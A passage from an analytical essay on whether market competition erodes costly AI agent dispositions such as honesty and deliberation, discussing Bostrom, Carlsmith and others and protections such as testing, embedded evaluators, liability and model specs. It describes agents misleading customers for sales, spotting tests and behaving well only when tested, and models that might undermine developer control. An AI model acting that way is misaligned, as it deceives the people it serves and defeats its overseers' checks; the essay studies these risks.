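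They also describe how to switch to small models. The operator logs what the agent's large model reads and writes, removes private data, sorts the calls into recurring tasks and fine-tunes a small model for each. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples should be enough. They estimate that these specialists could handle 40% to 70% of the model calls in three well-known open-source agents, but they did not build the replacements to test the estimate. In Arize's *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak calls the work a position piece rather than a new benchmark or method.

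The researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, and their evidence includes NVIDIA's own small models and its software for running them. They say the views are their own and not their employer's. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run the largest models, so its commercial interest isn't entirely in favor of small ones.

The researchers answer several objections. One is that a large model understands language better, even in a narrow job. They reply that fine-tuning makes up the difference and that agents can break hard problems into simple steps. They give more ground to the objection that large shared models may be cheaper after all. A developer serving thousands of operators can keep its machines busy, while a shop's specialist model may sit unused overnight and need staff to maintain it. The researchers accept that which option is cheaper varies from case to case.

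Prices in late 2026 strengthen this objection. At 50 cents per million output tokens, Claude Haiku 5.5 could produce 3,000 tokens of reasoning for each of a million complaints for $1,500, compared with $30,000 for GPT-6.2 Sol. If the small general model can do the job, a shop gets most of the saving on reasoning without training anything, and the model keeps its developer's safety training. Training a specialized model makes more sense for a very large operator, or for a bank that can't send its customers' data to another company.

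The way operators would train specialist models is more worrying for dispositions than the models' size. Belcak and colleagues suggest filtering the logged examples by whether the whole task succeeded. If success means a sale, the filter removes a conversation in which the agent admitted that the warranty didn't cover water damage and the customer left without buying. The specialist learns from the conversations that remain, so the operator has selected against honesty while trying only to clean up its data. The examples may also omit rare situations, since one that comes up once in a million runs has at most a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 examples.

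Another survey in favour of small models, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), proposes keeping large ones for difficult cases, including safety-critical judgment. That protects people only if the system recognises such cases and passes them to the large model. A small specialist model trained on closed tickets may treat the fifth complaint this week about the same batch of kettles as another refund and not escalate it.

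## The long-run argument that competition removes whatever has no use

Splitting a support agent's work among small specialist models can save money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar idea much further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), imagining a society in which every part of a mind is for hire and asking whether competition there would leave anything we value. He was arguing against the "Panglossian" view that we can trust evolution to go on producing better forms of life, and he didn't predict that nothing we value would survive.

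His argument covers much more than deployed agents, over a much longer time. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Minds become software that people can copy, take apart and recombine.
2. The most productive kinds of mind may lack consciousness, or any interest in play, art and friendship.
3. Minds that can copy themselves multiply until most of them earn barely enough to keep running.
4. More productive kinds then displace less productive ones.
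5. No authority or agreement stops them.

Conclusion: consciousness, play, art and friendship disappear, or shrink to a negligible share of the world.

### Outsourcers and tireless workers

The first of Bostrom's two scenarios begins with uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it as a computer program. Some uploads make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to connect parts of one mind to parts of another. Parts built to a common standard work together better and earn more. So an upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts. It might also rent a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to manage its life. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves may enjoy it, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted over time.

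The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom suggests this might not happen if the parts of a mind need to fit together so closely that something like a human mind remains the most efficient combination. He sees no compelling reason to count on this, because our kind of mind may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do dull work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Love, jokes and games helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help anyone compete in future. The workers wouldn't necessarily be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging their lives by how we would feel in their place. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of his later book, minds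 that like working would probably be the ones that spread. Their happiness might depend on whether happiness helps a mind work harder. If it does, enjoying work is a useful disposition, though enjoying anything else could still be a disadvantage.

### Why past evolution gives no assurance

Bostrom argues that evolution's record of producing consciousness, language and reason is not a good reason to trust it, because we would see the same record even if such success were extremely rare. Suppose intelligent life arises on only one in 1,000 of the planets where life begins. Everyone who wonders about evolution still lives on a planet where it arose, just as they would if it arose on all of them. We therefore can't infer from the record how often evolution succeeds.

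Evolution may not keep minds like ours, even if it reliably leads to them. Bostrom points out that human preferences aren't well adapted to present conditions. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. Many couples have fewer children than they could support. These preferences, together with the slowness of human reproduction, have let the economy grow faster than the population, which is why average incomes have risen.

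Software minds could reproduce far faster. Suppose the economy doubled every year and the number of copies doubled every week. After ten weeks, 1,024 times as many copies would share an economy about 14% larger, and average income per copy would fall to about a nine-hundredth of its original level. Copying would slow only when most copies could no longer afford to make more, and by then they would have no money to spare for a hobby.

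Today's agents own nothing, and operators start a copy only when they have work for it. But operators can lose their slack in a similar way. If any firm can run the same support agent, competition pushes the price of handling a complaint down towards the cost of the tokens, leaving little profit to pay for extra checking.

### Play and art as signals

Animals and people have many traits and habits that seem wasteful, and some of these persist because they are signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail is a burden, but only a fit peacock can grow a splendid one, so peahens can use it to choose a mate. Perhaps play, art and even consciousness would survive among advanced minds for the same reason.

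Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many showy displays exist to attract mates, and software can reproduce without them. Advanced minds may have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. A bank already prefers a statement of someone's assets to an expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make display even less useful. Finally, a signal that uses up resources need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and a future signal could be just as wasteful.

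The second reason is especially strong for copied agents. A shop can test a support agent on past customer complaints and would learn nothing useful from the agent's taste in poetry.

### Dying out and holding a smaller share

Bostrom describes two ways conscious agents with interests beyond work could lose. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without declining in number, but make up a shrinking share of the population and own a shrinking share of its wealth.

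Suppose 990 such agents share a world with 10 agents that care only about growth. The first group grows by 1% a year and the second by 3%. After 500 years the first group is about 145 times its original size, but its share of the population has fallen from 99% to about 0.5%.

Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the second group has taken resources that the first could have used for something worthwhile. He also doubts that the first group could keep its property, since powerful rivals might steal it or get governments to change the laws. But he doesn't think extinction is certain even in open conflict. Unlike plants competing for light, agents can form alliances, and some of the less productive ones might join the winning side in return for permanent protection.

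If competition makes honest AI agents rare but doesn't eliminate them, a hospital that insists on an honest agent may still find one, since it needs only one honest model on the market. A customer who takes whatever agent a shop provides will probably not get an honest one, because that depends on what most agents are like.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to these questions in a 2025 talk. He separated two problems that discussions of competition often run together.

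Some races leave every participant worse off than they could be. Suppose two countries each spend 20% of their income on weapons because the other does, and would be equally secure if both spent 5%. Both would gain from an agreement. Two shops could be in a similar position if each would like its agent to tell customers the truth about warranties, but expects to lose sales if only its own agent does. Carlsmith doesn't think agreements are easy to reach or enforce. Still, everyone involved has a reason to want one, and better technology may make promises easier to verify.

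An agreement of this kind doesn't work if one shop is willing to mislead its customers. Carlsmith thinks the harder problem is competing against agents that don't want the competition to stop.

### When good agents can't copy the winners

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a hopeful answer to that problem too. The idea is that whatever an AI with bad goals does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. For example, an agent that wants to make people happy and one that wants to make paperclips can make the same investments and build the same defences, and they differ only in what they eventually do with their gains.

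Under this assumption, good values don't affect how fast an agent spreads in the copying model. Agents that behave identically until the competition is over spread at the same rate, whatever they plan to do afterwards. If the assumption is false, good values can make an agent spread more slowly.

Carlsmith's main example of how it could fail is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose a locust reaches a new galaxy and can burn all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip maker needs the galaxy for paperclips, so it would gladly agree with its rivals that nobody should burn it. The locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn galaxies.

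Small differences in growth add up. Suppose two firms start at equal size and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests all its profit, while the other spends a tenth of its profit on things its owners value and so grows by 9% a year. After 100 years, the second firm owns about 29% of their combined wealth.

The second firm could reinvest everything now and spend the money later, which works well for art or charity but not for honesty. An agent that misleads customers for ten years so that it can be honest afterwards has already misled them. Deliberation and reflection also have to happen while the agent is working. Copying a rival's strategy can therefore protect an agent's goals, but it is a poor way to protect dispositions that affect how the agent competes.

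Carlsmith lists several other ways good agents could be at a disadvantage. They may refuse to lie or steal, or to use a profitable strategy that causes suffering. They may have to protect fragile humans, which Sotala also expects to handicap AI systems that are friendly to people. And an agent that doesn't care what its successors value doesn't have to spend resources making sure they share its values. A developer saves resources in the same way if it never checks whether its new model is as honest as the old one.

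He also suggests that agents that reflect less or take fewer precautions may have an advantage, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. If the most profitable strategy causes great suffering, an agent that reflects might reject it and earn less than one that never considers the suffering.

Whether that edge lasts depends on who is harmed by the agent's mistakes. Users who suffer from their own agent's mistakes may choose a more careful one next time, but a shop whose agent never reconsiders a harsh refund rule saves money on both tokens and refunds. Over a very long time, reckless agents and their users might also ruin themselves, but they could do a lot of damage to everyone else first.

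People who rely on AI to compete for them may face another disadvantage. In the comments on Christiano's post, the writer Wei Dai argues that humans make mistakes and may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it, so an AI that respects its user's mistaken wishes will do worse than one with no user to obey. Christiano replies that such an AI should follow what its user would want on reflection, which includes gathering resources whose value the user can't yet see. An agent that works this way still has to spend time asking questions to find out what its user would want.

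The locust is an extreme opponent, and Carlsmith admits that choosing it from all possible value systems is a bit of a cheat. Real competition might never produce one. But he also thinks competition gradually pushes agents in that direction, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may gain an advantage. He thinks the best futures would need some limits on competition, although he finds the power required to enforce them frightening too.

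### Competition also produced kindness and curiosity

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks.

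Millidge argues that competition also gave humans their values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so friendship and affection were an advantage. Anger helped people punish cheats. Play and curiosity led them to try new things and learn. On this view, people give slack too much credit, because creatures that drift away from what works mostly become worse at surviving without becoming better in any other way.

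According to Millidge, this cooperation needs roughly equal power, gains from trade, communication, memory of past dealings, ways to stop cheating, and limits on how much anyone can calculate. Copied agents would easily meet some of these conditions, since they could communicate very quickly and might keep perfect records. But in Willis and colleagues' games, agents in groups of 64 couldn't tell who had held back, and cooperation collapsed. Today's agents also don't compete for themselves. A support agent can remember that it was honest with a customer, but the shop decides whether to copy the agent.

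The limit on calculation matters because a moral rule saves people from working out each time whether cheating would be profitable. A very capable AI could work it out. Suppose a support agent spends 500 tokens, or half a cent at $10 per million, looking for a lie that would earn $20. The search is profitable if it finds one more than once in 4,000 conversations. Below that rate, a habit of telling the truth is cheaper. Cost pressure could therefore protect honesty in jobs where lies are rarely profitable, but only if the agent tells the truth without thinking about it.

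Curiosity could also survive in a smaller share of agents than of people. Each child has to learn about the world, but one software agent can pass a discovery to all the others. In the earlier example, a 5-cent detour had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a shortcut. An operator handling ten million complaints could try the detour on 5,000 of them for $250 and have more than a 99% chance of finding the shortcut. The other 99.95% of its runs wouldn't need to explore. Competition would have kept curiosity because it was useful, but only in very few agents.

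In the discussion under *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, one commenter objects that acting like a friend because it is useful is different from caring about a friend, and that someone who only acts like a friend will betray an ally when the situation changes. The commenter thinks a sufficiently strategic AI wouldn't need curiosity either, since it could decide to explore whenever exploring was worthwhile. It could also use extra computer chips to run more copies of itself instead of looking for allies.

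This objection is strongest for the distant future, when it may matter most whether anyone truly cares about anyone else. A customer today needs an agent to tell the truth about a warranty, whatever the agent's reasons. Those reasons start to matter when a lie would be profitable and nobody could detect it.

Another commenter worries about who would belong to these cooperating groups. Corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only corporations would have nobody in it who could benefit. AIs could likewise cooperate well with each other and leave out humans, or any being with experiences.

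### What might survive anyway

Carlsmith sees some merit in the optimistic case for a locust world. Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning, so competition would favour intelligence. Nobody knows how consciousness arises, but if any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world is conscious, competition can't remove consciousness without also removing those useful abilities.

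Self-reflection might survive in the same way, but that depends on what the agent reflects on. Checking its own methods reduces errors, which gives its owner a reason to pay for it, while questioning whether the task is worth doing may just cause a delay. In an economy of copied modules, a firm could also put a self-checking module in charge of many parts that never reflect. The whole system might then be very intelligent even if some of its parts lack the qualities we associate with an intelligent person.

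Competitive success also depends on the setting and the opponent, as Carlsmith points out. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. One strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Several kinds of agent can then persist, and a disposition that is a disadvantage in one setting may be useful in another. For instance, honest agents can do well among buyers who check agents' claims.

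But variety doesn't guarantee that any particular disposition survives. A million kinds of agent could differ in skill, manner and price and still all avoid unprofitable thinking, because nearly all would run on tokens that someone pays for.

The last reply is that work can be separated from the values it serves. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' love for their children directs it. AI agents could similarly do all the competing and hand the proceeds to people, who would spend them on play, art and friendship. The agents could be dull, tireless specialists while people kept these parts of their lives.

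This point considerably weakens the second of Bostrom's scenarios, if people keep control of the proceeds. The point holds fairly well for curiosity, since a person can be curious even if their accounting software isn't. It holds poorly for honesty, because a customer deals with the shop's agent, not its owner. The owner also needs truthful reports from the agents to know whether they are still serving the owner's values.

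People could also lose control in other ways. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud says nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to stay protected once AI can do all human work.

### Whether people will choose the future

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The best historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. But early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Nobody chose this way of life for humanity, and nobody at the time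 could have organised an alternative.

Assadi describes two ways this could happen again. Competition might settle into a stable state that lasts indefinitely. It might also change what the competitors want, so that even if they later stop competing and choose deliberately, they choose according to values that competition has given them. The second could begin with fairly ordinary AI agents. If people eventually ask AI advisers how to limit competition, the advisers' honesty and willingness to question aims will affect what they choose.

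Many inefficient practices survive today. For example, countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that their survival may be temporary. Modern societies are unusually rich, and technology changes so quickly that conditions shift before competition can find the best practice for them. Costly dispositions in AI models may survive for a similar reason. If one takes 86 rounds of selection to become rare, a new generation of models may arrive long before then. If progress slowed, operators would have more time to remove from a stable model any disposition whose benefits they didn't measure.

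Assadi names three conditions that could let people choose. One is a world government. Another is strong coordination between independent powers, as among the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who took turns at the best spots and enforced the arrangement themselves. The third is technology that makes defence much easier than attack, so a group can ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them.

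If competition is bound to set the future when all three are missing, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who put the probabilities of these three conditions at 70%, 60% and 50% must accept at least a 21% chance, before allowing for extinction or an AI takeover. Assadi doesn't propose specific numbers. The formula mainly shows how confident someone must be about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the possibility.

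The starting assumption is stronger than it looks, though, because competition could continue between great powers without determining every practice inside them. A country can require honest warranty advice from all its shops without a world government, because a shop abroad can't easily undercut them if the law also covers its sales in that country. The country would come under pressure only if honest advice made it much weaker than its rivals.

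### Competition as the engine of adaptation

The economist Robin Hanson worries much more about a lack of competition than about competition itself. In 2026 he argued that selection has usually been strongest in parts of life that people consider harsh or "evil". Foragers condemned bullying and secret alliances, but in his view they became cleverer mostly by forming secret alliances while appearing to serve the group. He says war drove cultural change among farmers, and capitalism has driven it in industrial societies.

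Hanson thinks culture has recently escaped much of this competitive pressure. Wealth and peace allow people to adopt norms that feel good but don't help their societies last. Since today's values are changing quickly anyway, he sees little sense in a world government that protects them from competition. He thinks anyone who wants to preserve something, such as open inquiry, should make it part of a package that can compete. He expects that package to give capitalism a larger role, and he has some hope because capitalists make, own and shape AI.

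His advice fits the copying model in one respect. Slack can stop selection against a disposition, but it doesn't repair by-product loss. When a disposition earns money, people notice if it disappears and pay to bring it back.

But a practice can spread without benefiting the people who live with it, as farming did. A package of practices that includes open inquiry might also compete better without it. Hanson needs to explain why rivals can't copy the profitable parts and drop the rest. Operators of AI agents often can, because they can change instructions, effort settings and models separately. One commenter on his essay asks why psychopaths are so rare if "evil" traits are more adaptive. Part of the answer may be that people find cheats and refuse to deal with them, which depends on someone being able to check.

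### What today's agents could test

Experiments on current agents can test parts of the long-run argument, but several of its premises concern a world that doesn't exist yet.

| Premise | What today's agents could tell us |
|---|---|
| Valued dispositions reduce measured results per dollar | A good deal: researchers can compare versions of an agent that differ in honesty, deliberation, curiosity or reflection |
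| Cheaper versions displace the others | Something: researchers could follow operators' choices over several years |
| Developers don't restore what competition removes | Something: researchers can test each new release and the agents that operators build on it |
| Copies multiply until they have no slack | Very little: today's agents don't own resources or decide when to copy themselves |
| The most productive minds lack consciousness or play | Almost nothing: today's designs cover few of the possible minds, and nobody knows how to test for consciousness |
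| Nobody ever stops the competition | Nothing: this depends on future politics and technology |

The simulated market that charged Claude agents for every token put them under something like subsistence pressure. But the researchers set the prices, so the result is evidence about what strong selection can do, not about whether a future economy would select that strongly.

A good result today would also be limited evidence. If agents stayed honest for the next ten years because developers kept retraining them, that would count against premise 5 of the argument about deployed agents. Bostrom could accept that result and still ask what would happen once minds could copy themselves and nobody was able or willing to retrain them.

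## How costly dispositions could be protected

The argument about deployed agents needs all five of its premises, so there are several places to intervene.

| Protection | Premise it works on | Who has to act | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the disposition | 2 (it adds nothing to what buyers measure) | Buyers and outside evaluators | Time, and access to private information | Agents learn to pass the test |
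| Penalise its absence | 3 (people choose by result per dollar) | Lawmakers, courts and regulators | Investigations and lawsuits | Too few omissions come to light |
| Train it back in | 5 (nothing restores it) | Developers | Training, and some lost business | Operators undo it, or the developer changes its policy |
| Agree that every agent will have it | 1 (agents differ) | Competitors, or a government | Less choice and perhaps higher prices | Someone cheats, or a court forbids the agreement |
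| Control selection worldwide | 3 and 4 (people copy the cheaper agents) | A world authority | Freedom to experiment | The authority itself goes wrong |

With a penalty in place, operators still choose by result per dollar, but a different agent may come out cheapest.

### Testing for the disposition itself

A shop owner who wants an honest support agent can pay someone to pose as a customer and ask questions whose true answers would lose a sale. If the agent misleads people in 5% of such conversations, a tester who holds 60 of them has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At 8 cents each, the conversations cost $4.80 in tokens, though someone also has to read the answers. If the owner uses the results to choose between agents, an honest agent gives its seller an advantage.

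The other dispositions take more preparation to test. To test deliberation, the owner could plant 100 accounts in which the shop owes customers more than they ask for, and count how many the agent notices. The owner could test reflection with an instruction that defeats its own purpose, and curiosity with a run of complaints about one batch of kettles.

An owner who profits from misleading answers has no reason to run any of these tests. Consumer groups, regulators or customers' own buying agents would have to run them, and will do so often only if the tests are cheap. They can pose as customers without the shop's permission, but they can't plant accounts in its database.

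Agents may also recognise that someone is testing them. Suppose an agent misleads 5% of real customers but spots four tests out of five and behaves perfectly in those. It then misleads the tester in only 1% of conversations, so a tester who holds 60 conversations has less than a 50% chance of catching it. Developers have a similar problem with their own tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A random sample of past conversations with real customers is harder to game, provided the shop hands over the records.

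### Evaluators inside the developers

Buyers can test only the agents on sale, and a model may have lost a disposition long before it goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for some risks, because developers use models internally before releasing them. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying model behavior.

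In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

Anthropic began giving outside evaluators employee-like access in October, starting with six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

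An evaluator can evidently disagree in public with the company that gave it access. METR published two reports on Anthropic in early November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories it had announced in October would have allowed. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential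 information that could help other developers move faster. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with narrower arrangements for four assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal calculations, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce and Apollo Research will work on questions closer to honesty.

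Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, but that this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff, can ask for redactions, and doesn't let Transluce publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will list the access it asked for and didn't get. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

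*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a programme in which six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control. They can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four choices but thinks the programme falls well short of what Altman promised.

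Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

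Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close socially to the people it evaluates. The point about authority seems the most serious, because a bank can't decline an examination. Anthropic had already declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

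Evaluators of this kind could protect honesty at the developer, where one decision affects thousands of operators. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed a common form of deception, OpenAI could correct both the tests and the next model. But the evaluators will not see what a shop adds to its agent's instructions or how low it sets the effort level. They also focus on deception, subversion and catastrophic risk, so an agent could stop noticing underpaid refunds without anyone inside the developer looking for the change.

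### Making omissions expensive

Lawmakers can leave the operator's measurements alone and change what an omission costs. Gary Becker, the economist who expected competition to drive out prejudiced employers, also analysed crime as a choice that depends on the size of the punishment and the chance of receiving it. For an operator that cares only about money, skipping a check stops being profitable when:

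penalty × chance of detection > saving

Suppose skipping a check saves the operator 5 cents per task, and someone catches the omission once in 10,000 tasks. The penalty then has to exceed $500 for skipping to lose money on average. Over a million tasks, the operator saves $50,000 and can expect about 100 penalties. It still gains about $10,000 if each penalty is $400, but loses about $10,000 if each is $600.

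Deterring a profitable lie takes a much larger penalty. If a false answer about a warranty earns the shop $20, one buyer in 50 discovers it, and one in 100 of those complains to a regulator, then only one lie in 5,000 is reported. The penalty for each reported lie therefore has to exceed $100,000. A small shop can't pay many fines of that size, and once a fine would bankrupt the owner, making it larger has no extra deterrent effect. Very large fines could also lead shops to have their agents refuse all warranty questions, which would prevent lies without helping customers.

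Raising the chance of detection is often a better approach. If a regulator reviewed one task in 100 and always recognised the omission, a penalty just over $5 would protect the 5-cent check. A review by another AI agent might cost 3 cents, or 0.03 cents averaged over all tasks. Review works for false statements because they appear in the transcript. It works less well for missing deliberation, because short reasoning may mean either that the agent skipped something or that it had nothing to consider.

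Ordinary liability makes an operator compensate people for harm. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but the tribunal did not let the airline avoid responsibility by blaming the chatbot.

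Compensation deters too little when most victims never claim it. Suppose one warranty holder in 50 needs a $300 repair for water damage that the agent falsely said was covered. If they all insist on the repair and the shop pays, they all get the cover they were promised, and the false answer costs the shop $6 per warranty. If only one in ten of them insists, the cost falls to 60 cents, and the shop still keeps its $20 profit on each sale. Penalties therefore have to make up for the compensation that victims don't claim.

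The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in 2026 that may show how far existing law reaches. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency was relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

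Subpoenas can raise the chance of detection considerably, because they reach records that no customer sees. An inquiry can also affect a company before any penalty, and Anthropic said this one could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. But an inquiry isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company broke a specific rule or an earlier order. For many first offences, the penalty in the formula is therefore zero, apart from legal costs and bad publicity.

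The inquiry also concerns developers. Much of the pressure against honesty comes from operators. A shop that expects to pay for its agent's false statements has a reason to demand an honest agent from its supplier. If only the developer pays, the developer has to police thousands of shops.

Deception law could also encourage companies to promise less, because that may be the cheapest way to avoid an accusation. A company that promises careful, honest agents and doesn't deliver them may be deceiving its customers, whereas one that promised nothing is harder to accuse.

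### Training the disposition back in

Developers do publish something like promises, in documents that describe how they want their models to behave and that guide training. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of its detailed style guidance, and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to avoid outright lies and also false impressions created through technically true statements. The support agent used 300 tokens to rewrite a sentence that was misleading in this second way.

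A standard like this can restore a disposition for every operator at the next release. The developer has to do some training and loses some business from operators who wanted a more compliant agent. But general values are harder to check than rules. People can tell from sixty conversations whether a model lies about warranties, but they may not agree on whether it showed enough care.

OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the other values, and considers instructions to be usually the clearest signal of what people value. But the shop and its customer may intend different things. If the shop tells its agent not to mention exclusions unless asked, the customer's protection depends on the limits OpenAI sets on such instructions.

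Developers also offer operators effort settings that can undo part of a model's training. A model trained to correct misleading sentences may not detect them if the operator sets its effort to "none". Training protects honesty best when it makes honesty a habit that needs no extra reasoning. A developer could set a minimum effort level for sensitive tasks, but operators would then pay for reasoning they hadn't asked for.

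Fine-tuning can remove a disposition more thoroughly. A developer that fine-tunes models for operators on its own servers could repeat its tests on each new version before anyone uses it. Testing a version on a thousand conversations at 8 cents each would cost $80. A hundred harmful requests would have been enough to reveal the drop in refusals that Hahm and colleagues found after training Llama on ordinary web tasks. If a version failed, the developer could repair it or refuse to run it. It could take the same steps after compressing a model, and compression methods that preserve safety already exist. The developer can't enforce any of this once it has published the model's parameters, because operators can fine-tune their own copies.

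These protections depend on developers keeping to their standards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, which shows that a company can withdraw a written safety commitment without anyone else's consent. In November, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the decision as one of their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The criticism was a real penalty, but it came nine months after the decision and did not restore the commitments.

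Anthropic could still slow down after dropping the commitments. Cotra notes that by September both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which agents misbehaved. That month Anthropic also made a new unilateral commitment to admit evaluators, and it had begun carrying this out by mid-October. Public attention may have influenced these decisions more than the wording of any policy did.

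A pause is also a much harder test than a standard of conduct, because rivals can overtake a company while it pauses. A developer that trains its models not to lie about warranties loses only the business of operators who want them to lie, and may attract other operators. This kind of honesty could therefore last longer than a promise to pause, particularly if people come to expect it early. Careful deliberation is less protected, because operators pay for it on every task and few customers can tell when it disappears.

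### Agreeing not to compete on it

If every developer kept the same disposition, operators would have no cheaper variant to copy. But developers who agree to keep it risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. An agreement to slow development can look much like an agreement to sell less, and customers may end up paying the same for a worse product.

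In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, and OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

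Amodei's request makes sense if companies avoid useful conversations because they fear lawsuits, and the subscribers' suit gives them some reason for that fear. The argument against a waiver is that companies could use it to protect their profits. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

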